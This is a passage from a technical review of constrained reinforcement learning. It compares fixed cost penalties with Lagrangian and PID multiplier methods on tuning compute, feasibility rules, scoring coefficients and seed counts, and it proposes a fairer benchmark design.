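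PID did much worse with its single configuration. On the goal task, its average cost was 27 against a limit of 10. Its gains were probably too small. If the cost had stayed 17 over the limit for all 1,750 updates, a K_I of 0.0001 would have raised the multiplier by only about 3. A few trial runs with larger gains might have fixed this.

Unequal amounts of tuning therefore make it hard to compare the two approaches, because the imbalance can favor either one. The gradient update came closer to the limit with no search than the fixed weight did after 250 runs on each task, but nobody knows how well either automatic method would have done with 250 runs. Many early comparisons had the opposite imbalance. They tested a few widely spaced weights against an algorithm that its inventors knew how to set up.

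Giving both methods the same number of tuning runs wouldn't completely settle which is harder to tune. Twenty-five runs can test one penalty weight in fine steps, but testing every combination of three values for each of the three PID gains takes 27.

### What does the search cost?

A run in this study took about 23 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). Training at 25 penalty weights with ten seeds each takes 250 runs per task, or about 5,750 core-hours. Training one automatic method at one limit takes ten runs, or about 230 core-hours. On these figures, the penalty takes 25 times as much computation.

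Most of that gap comes from running ten seeds for each weight. That makes sense in a study of how cost changes with the weight, but a designer looking for one good weight doesn't need such precise results for the other 24 weights. The table below lists searches that take less compute for a single task and limit. Every row except the first two includes ten final runs with fresh seeds.

| Method | Search runs | Total runs | Core-hours |
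|---|---|---|---|
| 25 fixed weights, ten seeds, no final runs | 250 | 250 | 5,750 |
| Automatic update, one configuration | 0 | 10 | 230 |
| 25 fixed weights, one seed | 25 | 35 | 805 |
| Fixed weight by bisection, one seed | 7 | 17 | 391 |
| Fixed weight by bisection, three seeds | 21 | 31 | 713 |
| Gradient update, five starting values and five step sizes, one seed | 25 | 35 | 805 |
| PID, three values of each gain, one seed | 27 | 37 | 851 |

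Bisection with seven runs reduces the ratio from 25 to 1.7. Two of the runs would test the ends of the study's range, 0.1 and 10, and five between them would narrow the weight to within a factor of 1.15, which is slightly finer than the grid in the full sweep.

Bisection is vulnerable to noise. At some weights in this study, cost varied so much between seeds that a single run could easily look safe or very unsafe, and one early misleading result sends the rest of the search to the wrong half of the range. Training three seeds at each weight reduces this risk but brings the total compute close to that of the one-seed sweep. Bisection is also slow, because each run has to finish before the next can start, while a sweep can train all its agents at once.

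A sweep is more worthwhile when the designer has several cost limits in mind, because it measures the cost at every weight, so the same 25 weights serve any limit in the range. Spoor and colleagues recommend using their own curves of cost against weight this way. With five limits and ten final runs for each, a one-seed sweep takes 75 runs in total, only 1.5 times the 50 needed by an automatic method that works at its defaults. A full ten-seed sweep takes 300 runs, six times as many as the automatic method.

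Tuned multiplier settings may not carry over easily between limits. For example, with the same step size, an ordinary multiplier can fall 40 times faster at a limit of 400 than at a limit of 10. The results above suggest that this difference doesn't always matter, at least for the gradient update.

A constrained algorithm can take as much tuning as a fixed penalty weight if the multiplier's own settings need a search. Trying five starting values and five step sizes means testing 25 combinations, the same number as in the sweep of fixed weights. Trying three values for each of the three PID gains means testing 27. Someone who has to repeat this search for every task would gain nothing from a constrained algorithm unless it produced better policies.

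### When is each one cheaper?

Which method takes fewer training runs largely depends on whether the multiplier's settings transfer between tasks. Suppose a designer needs only one trained agent per task rather than ten final runs. Finding a penalty by bisection takes seven runs on each task, and the last of them can supply the agent. A PID controller takes 27 search runs once, then one run per task if the gains transfer. The penalty therefore takes fewer runs in total for up to four tasks, and the controller takes fewer for five or more. If the default multiplier settings work from the start, the constrained algorithm takes fewer runs even for one task.

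The evidence that settings transfer is mixed. Tessler and colleagues used one set of settings to bring five of six robots close to the same torque limit, and the gradient update in the 25-weight study did as well or better. But Gronauer found no configuration that met the limits on every task in his suite, and the reproduction of Tessler and colleagues' cheetah experiment needed a larger step size. Rescaling the reward and cost gradients should help, because it removes one reason settings fail to transfer.

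A designer may have to train more than once even with a good multiplier. On Ant, the gradient update ended 11% over the limit, so a designer with a strict requirement would have had to train again with a lower limit, and perhaps a third time if the first guess was wrong. Tuning the limit this way is usually much easier than tuning a penalty weight, because the designer knows which direction to move the limit and roughly how far.

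With several constraints, the advantage shifts towards multipliers, because changing one penalty weight can affect every cost and a designer can't bisect each weight separately. Multipliers also have the advantage when training happens on a real robot, because every failed run takes time and may damage an expensive machine, and bisection deliberately starts with a weight that is too low.

A fixed penalty makes more sense when the designer already knows how much return to give up to avoid an unsafe event. It also makes more sense when simulation takes little compute, there is only one quantity to penalize, and the designer wants to see several trade-offs before choosing a limit.

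A designer can also combine the two approaches by training once with a Lagrangian method, then using the multiplier's average value late in training as the fixed weight in a second run. In the classification test, this would have given a weight of 1.83 after the first run. The weight would be less reliable if the multiplier never settled, and both runs would have to scale reward and cost the same way. Still, this could reduce the search for a penalty weight to two or three runs.

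## How much of the reported advantage depends on the way methods are evaluated?

Two teams could train the same agents and still disagree about which method is best, because the result depends on the cost limit, which agents count as safe, and how the final score weighs return against cost. Readers can check many of these choices by rescoring published averages, without training anything.

### One limit or several

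A fixed-penalty agent isn't given the cost limit, so its cost may end up far below the limit, in which case it has given up return for extra safety that the evaluation doesn't reward.

This happened on the circle task in the 25-weight study by Spoor and colleagues. At a limit of 25, PID won with a return of 46.1 and a cost of 23.4, while the fixed weight had a return of 45.2 and a cost of 4.8. PID's agents earned 2% more and incurred nearly five times the cost. The study trained six groups of agents on this task, using three methods at two limits. If someone rescored all six at any limit from 5 to 23, this fixed-weight group would have the highest return within the limit. At a limit of 10, for example, it would beat the groups trained for that limit, whose returns were between 41.3 and 43.4. (The automatic methods might have done better if the team had also trained them for limits of 15 or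 20.)

Winners also changed between the two limits that the study did use, and only Walker2d had the same winner at both. On the four navigation tasks, PID won three and the gradient update won none at the usual limit of 25, but these counts were reversed at a limit of 10. A paper that tested only one of these limits could have recommended either method, depending on which limit it used.

Part of the reason is that PID, with its weak gains, responded little to the limit on some tasks. On the goal task, its cost was 27.5 at a limit of 10 and 30.8 at a limit of 25. On the push task, it lost at a limit of 10 only because its cost, 10.7, was slightly over the limit.

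### Who counts as safe?

Researchers still use the strict rule from Safety Gym, which ranks every agent that exceeds the cost limit below every agent that stays within it. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, first checks each method against the limit and then compares reward among those that pass. The rule follows from the constrained problem, where an infeasible policy is not a solution. But researchers have to estimate an agent's average cost from a few training runs, and a small error in the estimate can move a method from first place to disqualification.

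On Walker2d with a cost limit of 25, PID and the gradient update had nearly equal returns, and PID lost because its average cost was 29.8, compared with 22.6 for the gradient update. But over ten runs, the standard deviation of the cost was 12.7 for PID and 5.6 for the gradient update. The 95% confidence interval for the average cost is therefore about 21 to 39 for PID and 19 to 27 for the gradient update. Both intervals contain 25, so these results don't establish that PID breaks the limit on average or that the gradient update meets it.

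No method won on the goal task with a limit of 25, because all three exceeded the limit on average. The fixed weight exceeded it by 0.48 and the gradient update by 0.52. With a tolerance of one unit, both would pass, and the fixed weight would win with a return of 23.8, compared with 22.8 for the gradient update.

The next table applies four feasibility rules to all 16 combinations of task and limit. Under each rule, the winner is the method with the highest average return among those that pass.

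| Rule for passing | Fixed weight | Gradient update | PID | No method passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost plus one standard deviation within the limit | 7 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Average cost within the limit | 2 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Average cost at most 10% over | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
| Average cost at most 30% over | 5 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The second row is the study's own count, and the fixed weight does worse there than in the other three rows. With a 10% tolerance, the three methods are almost level. The fixed weight gains three wins, on the goal task and on Hopper and Walker2d at a limit of 400, where it exceeded the limit by 2% to 7%.

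These extra wins somewhat overstate how well the fixed weight did. On Walker2d, its cost had a standard deviation of 319, so some runs must have far exceeded the limit. The seven wins in the first row are no better evidence for fixed penalties. One is on Ant at a limit of 25, where the fixed weight's average return was −2,602 and it won because neither of the other methods passed. The fixed weight does well under this rule mainly because it was often too cautious. A designer who wanted a safety margin would give the automatic methods a lower limit.

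### Adding return and violation together

An evaluation can use a single score instead of a pass-or-fail rule, usually return minus a coefficient times the violation. This avoids sudden disqualification, but someone has to choose the coefficient.

In Safety Gym's experiments, for example, CPO had a higher return than TRPO-Lagrangian but far more excess cost, so it ranks lower under the strict rule. An alternative score is return minus w times excess cost, both relative to PPO and averaged over all 18 tasks.

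| Algorithm | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 0.7 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO, ignoring cost | 0.53 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| CPO | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.31 |

TRPO ranks first when w is below about 0.58, CPO when w is between about 0.58 and 0.79, and TRPO-Lagrangian when w is higher. PPO and PPO-Lagrangian never rank first. Choosing w raises the same difficulty as choosing a penalty weight.

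Averaging over tasks also affects the ranking. At w = 1, CPO has the best score with both the Point and Car robots. TRPO-Lagrangian leads overall only because CPO scored so low with Doggo (−0.51).

When Ray and colleagues average excess cost, they count a run under the limit as having zero excess, so safe runs can't offset unsafe ones. For example, if the limit is 25 and two runs finish at costs of 20 and 30, their average cost is exactly 25 but their average excess is 2.5. A method that aims for the limit will therefore almost always show some violation on this measure, even if its average cost equals the limit. To allow for this, they require only that the average excess be within noise of zero.

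A study from DeepMind shows how much the coefficient can matter when fixed penalties are in the comparison. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, tested a Lagrangian method called MetaL, which also adjusts the multiplier's learning rate during training. They compared it with an ordinary Lagrangian method and with fixed weights of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, all built on the same algorithm, D4PG. The tasks used four simulated bodies, including a walker and a humanoid, with eight seeds per experiment. Their score, the penalised return, is

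> R − κ·max(0, J_c − d)

They set κ to 1,000. Returns on these tasks can't exceed 1,000, so they say this value gives performance and constraints equal weight. The last column below shows the score recalculated with κ at 5,000.

| Agent | Return | Overshoot | Score at κ = 1,000 | Score at κ = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, ignoring cost | 928 | 0.49 | 433 | −1,547 |
| Fixed weight 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 | −420 |
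| Fixed weight 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 | −179 |
| Fixed weight 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 | −499 |
| Fixed weight 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 | −667 |
| Ordinary Lagrangian | 648 | 0.17 | 479 | −201 |
| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 | −295 |

MetaL scores highest at κ = 1,000, as Calian and colleagues report, but the ranking changes with κ. The agent that ignores cost leads below about 26, MetaL from there to about 3,350, the fixed weight of 1 from there to about 12,900, and the ordinary Lagrangian method above that. The last two methods differ in overshoot by only 0.003, so they are effectively tied at high values of κ. MetaL's lead is real and covers a wide range of coefficients, but a designer who cared five times as much about violations would have picked a fixed penalty from the same table.

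The averages also include tasks that no agent can solve while meeting the limit. Calian and colleagues included these on purpose, because designers sometimes set impossible limits. The strict rule can't identify a best method on these tasks. The ordinary Lagrangian method does badly on them because it keeps pushing the agent to satisfy the constraint, and its return collapses. On tasks with achievable limits, the researchers found that MetaL and the ordinary method performed about equally well.

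In an impossible cart-and-pole task, the learning rate of MetaL's multiplier fell to almost nothing and the multiplier settled at one value. From then on, the agent trained with what the paper calls an "almost" fixed multiplier. MetaL, the best adaptive method in this study, therefore succeeded partly by finding a penalty weight during the run and then using it as a fixed penalty.

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues compare methods without using a coefficient to weigh cost against reward. They count how often each method wins, meaning it has the highest reward among methods with a cost under 25, and they report the share of tasks on which each method was safe. The totals cover eight tasks at three levels of difficulty.

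| Method | Wins, of 24 | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO, which alternates reward steps and cost steps | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO, ignoring cost | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost, a fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| PPOSauté, which shows the agent its safety budget | 1 | 25% |

PPO-Lagrangian ties with an agent that ignores safety when methods are ranked by wins, but it comes first when they are ranked by the share of tasks on which they stay within the safety limit. The fixed penalty, PPOCost, does poorly on both measures, although its results depend on the difficulty level. On the easiest level, PPOCost was within the limit on 88% of tasks, the same as PPO-Lagrangian and more than P3O or FOCOPS. On the hardest level, its share fell to 25%, while PPO-Lagrangian's rose to 100%. If Tomilin and colleagues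 used the same penalty coefficient at every level, PPOCost's drop is expected, because harder levels make violations more likely and a fixed coefficient doesn't increase to offset them.

### The final policy or the whole training run?

All the scores so far describe agents at or near the end of training. Performance at that stage is usually what matters if the agent learns in a simulator, but collisions during training also matter when a robot learns in a real building.

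Ray and colleagues recommend measuring safety during training by the cost rate, the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. In Safety Gym, a rate of 0.025 means that the average training episode had a cost of 25, which is the limit. They acknowledge that this choice may be controversial. One argument for it is that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events, and another is that it allows rough comparisons between training runs of different lengths. They prefer it to adding up only the cost above the limit, because an unsafe step does the same damage whether or not the episode's total exceeds 25.

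They also admit that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one, although the steady one is plainly better, and that the cost rate of a very long run can hide a terrible beginning.

Judging methods by cost rate, the average cost over all of training, instead of by the final policy can change the ranking of a fixed penalty and a Lagrangian method. Suppose the cost limit is 25. A Lagrangian agent starts with a multiplier of zero, averages a cost of 60 for the first 30% of training and then stays at 20. An agent with a fixed penalty has a cost of 24 throughout. Both finish within the limit, so if only the final policy counts, the one with the higher return wins. But the Lagrangian agent's average over the whole run is 32, so only the penalised agent meets the limit by that measure.

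This advantage can reverse depending on when the metric starts counting violations. *CSPO* measures violation frequency, the share of training epochs with an average cost over the limit, but leaves out the first 30% of training. In the example, the Lagrangian agent would have a violation frequency of zero. Leaving out the start makes sense for judging whether training has become stable, but not for judging how much damage the agent did while learning. *CSPO* also reports time to safety, which measures how long each violation lasts.

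In their work on ADRC, Zhang and colleagues separate how often episodes break the limit from how far they exceed it. Both numbers are necessary because they can rank agents in opposite orders. An agent that exceeds the limit by 5 in half of its episodes breaks it ten times as often as one that exceeds it by 50 in one episode out of 20, but by a tenth as much, so their average excess over all episodes is the same.

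None of these measures accounts for the order in which unsafe steps occur. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, argue that a long unbroken violation is worse than several brief ones with the same total cost. They also think the agent learns more from brief violations, because crossing the boundary repeatedly teaches it where the boundary is. Their measure, EMCC, divides the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode by the episode's length. It keeps the highest value in each batch of episodes, then averages these values over the worst 10% of batches in each third of training.

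EMCC and cost rate can rank two methods in opposite orders. On a circle task for the Point robot, Eckel and colleagues compared TRPO-Lagrangian with a Lagrangian version of SAC, neither of which ended within the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lower cost rate, 0.17 against 0.33, but in the middle third of training its EMCC was higher, 0.77 against 0.26. The SAC agent was unsafe more often but in shorter stretches.

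Eckel and colleagues' measure, EMCC, can give a better score to an agent that breaks the cost limit than to one that stays within it. In one of their test tasks, an agent has to approach the centre of a forbidden zone without entering it. TRPO-Lagrangian walked straight through the zone and finished with a cost of 9.4 against a limit of 5. Because the walk was short, its EMCC in the last two thirds of training was only 0.22. The only algorithm that reached the right place without breaking the limit had higher, and therefore worse, values of 0.28 and 0.32. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve, which would show that an agent like this had exceeded the limit.

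Batch size also affects the result. In the circle comparison, TRPO-Lagrangian collected 20 episodes per batch and the SAC version collected one. The highest of 20 values will usually be higher than a single value, even if the two agents behave identically, so part of the difference between 0.77 and 0.26 may come from batch size. All of these results are averages over only three seeds.

Episodes that end early cause a different distortion. A hopping robot that falls over after 100 steps can't accumulate much cost, so a low episode cost may mean that it hasn't learned to hop. During the first third of training on Hopper, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower episode cost than a competing method but much shorter episodes. Measured by EMCC, which divides by episode length, TRPO-Lagrangian was the more dangerous of the two.

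### Which cost, and which reward?

The cost an algorithm limits during training can differ from the cost the designer cares about. In the original CPO experiments, most of the published cost curves show the shaped cost, which includes predicted danger, because the algorithm constrained that cost.

Shaped cost can't be lower than true cost, so an agent at the limit on shaped cost can still be below it on true cost. Suppose agent A has a true cost of 15 and a shaped cost of 25, while agent B has a true cost of 24, a shaped cost of 36 and a higher return. If the limit of 25 applies to true cost, both agents meet it and B is better because of its higher return. If the limit applies to shaped cost, B exceeds it. Two agents that behave identically could also have different shaped costs because their prediction models learned different things. True cost is therefore the better measure for comparing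 methods, even if some of them train on something else.

"Constrained Policy Optimization" compares CPO agents trained with and without the shaped cost, measuring true cost in both cases. Shaping generally brought the agent closer to the limit, but CPO nearly met the limit without it.

Training and scoring differ more in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Its agents train under a survival constraint that applies at every step, but Safety-Gymnasium scores them on total cost per episode. On the Car button task, a version with a fixed weight either exceeded the cost limit or lost most of its reward. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between two definitions of safety rather than a failure of the method. That seems reasonable, though a designer with a limit on total cost would still have to choose another method.

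Rewards need the same care. If a program records a penalised agent's reward only after subtracting the penalty, the agent's return will look worse than it is. A bonus added to the reward can make the return look better than it is. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) gives a Lagrangian driving agent such a bonus, using a model that relates images to text, and warns that the two training curves for return are therefore not comparable.

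### How many runs are enough?

Because training is random, any ranking from a few seeds is uncertain. Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each CRAX task to measure this uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about ±90% of the average score with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. It narrows only slowly after that. On the hardest tasks it is still about ±30% with 20 seeds, because the agent sometimes learns nothing useful.

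Three seeds can also make a result look more certain than it is. On two of the eight tasks, the interval from the first three seeds was narrower than the one from all 20, because those three runs happened to give similar results. Safety Gym used three seeds and GUARD used two, so many of their single-task differences could be due to chance. Their averages over many tasks are more reliable.

A formula gives the number of runs needed to detect a difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, points out that halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between seeds, it calculates that each method needs 16 runs to establish a five-point gain and about 99 to establish a two-point gain. These figures match the usual formula for 5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

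> runs per method ≈ 15.7 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The table applies this to five comparisons in the 25-weight study, all of which used ten runs per method.

| Comparison | Difference | Standard deviation | Runs needed per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah at 25, return of PID and fixed weight | 103 | 77 | 9 |
| Circle at 25, return of PID and fixed weight | 0.94 | 1.0 | 19 |
| Walker2d at 25, cost of PID and gradient update | 7.2 | 9.8 | 30 |
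| HalfCheetah at 400, return of fixed weight and PID | 723 | 1,510 | 69 |
| Hopper at 400, return of PID and gradient update | 31 | 151 | about 380 |

Ten runs were enough to confirm the first of these results. Confirming PID's win on Hopper would take about 380 runs per method, and if the true difference is that small, it would matter to few designers. The fixed weight's only win on the running tasks is also unproven.

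The formula is a rough guide because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that scores are often skewed and recommends bootstrap intervals, which resample the actual runs instead of assuming a shape. It also warns about making many comparisons at once. Comparing three methods in pairs on 16 combinations of task and limit gives 48 comparisons. If the methods were all equally good, we would expect two or three of these to look significant at the 5% level.

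According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues found that several well-known improvements on a set of Atari games vanished or reversed after they accounted for statistical uncertainty. They recommend the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the runs before averaging. This works well for return, where it would stop one collapsed run on the ant task from pulling the average down to −2,602.

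Averaging costs with the interquartile mean can hide unsafe agents. Suppose the cost limit is 25, and six of eight agents have a cost of 10 while the other two have a cost of 100. The ordinary mean is 32.5, which is over the limit, but the interquartile mean is 10 because it drops both unsafe agents. A designer who trains one agent still has a one-in-four chance of getting an unsafe one.

Ordinary averages can also hide runs that break the cost limit, as Spoor and colleagues warn. The gradient update won the comparison on Walker2d at a limit of 25, but if its costs were normally distributed, about a third of its runs broke that limit.

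An average can also make a few passive agents look like a general improvement in safety. On the hardest driving task in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, the new method reduced the share of episodes with violations from 39% to 26%. But 29% of its episodes had zero cost and a return below 20, compared with 5% for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian. These episodes were concentrated in two of the ten training seeds. The paper concludes that passive cars may explain part of the improvement.

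### Choosing settings on the reported runs

Suppose a team tries 25 penalty weights with one run each and reports the best result. Even if all 25 are equally good, the best will be about two standard deviations above the average by luck. On the circle task, where the standard deviation of return is about 1, that would add about two points to the reported return, twice the difference between PID and the fixed weight. A method with only four candidates would gain less, about one standard deviation.

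Choosing among agents that appear to meet the limit has a similar effect on cost, because some of them will actually be over the limit and will have had a lucky run.

New runs of the chosen setting remove the bias. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which is not about safety, runs 200 tuning trials with seeds numbered from 100,000 upwards, so they cannot overlap with the seeds for the final results. Yun and colleagues apply the same principle within a run. They use ten test episodes to pick the best saved version of each agent, then evaluate that version on 1,000 episodes. With ten seeds, this gives 10,000 episodes per method. They report averages, the safety rate of the worst seed and the largest violation in any episode.

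Settings unrelated to safety can matter as much as the multiplier or penalty weight. Tomilin and colleagues found that reducing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and P3O on the Point push task from 25–34 to about 81. All three then overtook FOCOPS. In their sweeps, reward depended strongly on such shared settings and much less on safety-specific ones. Researchers who tune λ carefully but leave the clipping range at an unsuitable value could still rank the methods wrongly.

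### What would a fair test look like?

No study found so far measures how much of the reported advantage of constrained algorithms comes from the cost limit, how much from the scoring rule and how much from tuning. These shares would be hard to define because the choices interact. For instance, a tolerance of 10% helps the fixed weight mostly at the higher limits. But if researchers published the return and cost of every run, anyone could apply a different scoring rule and measure much of this without new training.

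A new comparison could avoid most of the problems above. One version would use the eight tasks from the 25-weight study and four methods: PPO with a fixed penalty subtracted from the reward, the gradient update, a PID multiplier and one trust-region or projection method.

1. Before training, choose the measure of cost, the tolerance and the main score. Use true cost per episode, without discounting or shaping, and record the task reward separately from any penalty or bonus.
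2. Give every method 30 tuning runs on each task. Let these cover shared settings such as the clipping range as well as penalty weights, step sizes and gains. Also report how each method does at its default settings, so that readers can see what the tuning added.
3. Use one set of seeds for tuning and a different set for the results.
4. Train each constrained method at five cost limits, including limits from the steep and flat parts of the task's return–cost curve. Train the fixed penalty at five weights chosen to cover the same range of costs.
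5. Train ten new agents at each of these five points and test each agent on 1,000 episodes. Add more seeds where the difference between two methods is small but would matter to a designer.
6. Draw the whole return–cost frontier for each method, with confidence intervals, and compare returns at equal cost. A fixed-penalty agent that finishes at a cost of 5 then competes with other agents at 5, and a small miss no longer disqualifies anyone.
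7. For each cost limit, report the share of agents whose average cost exceeds it, the worst agent's cost, and the cost rate over training. Publish the results for every seed.

With 30 tuning runs and 50 final runs for each method on each task, the test would require 2,560 runs, roughly the same amount of computing as the 2,480 runs Spoor and colleagues made. A faster simulator would reduce the computing time. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full set of CRAX experiments, which takes two weeks on one graphics processor, would take close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.
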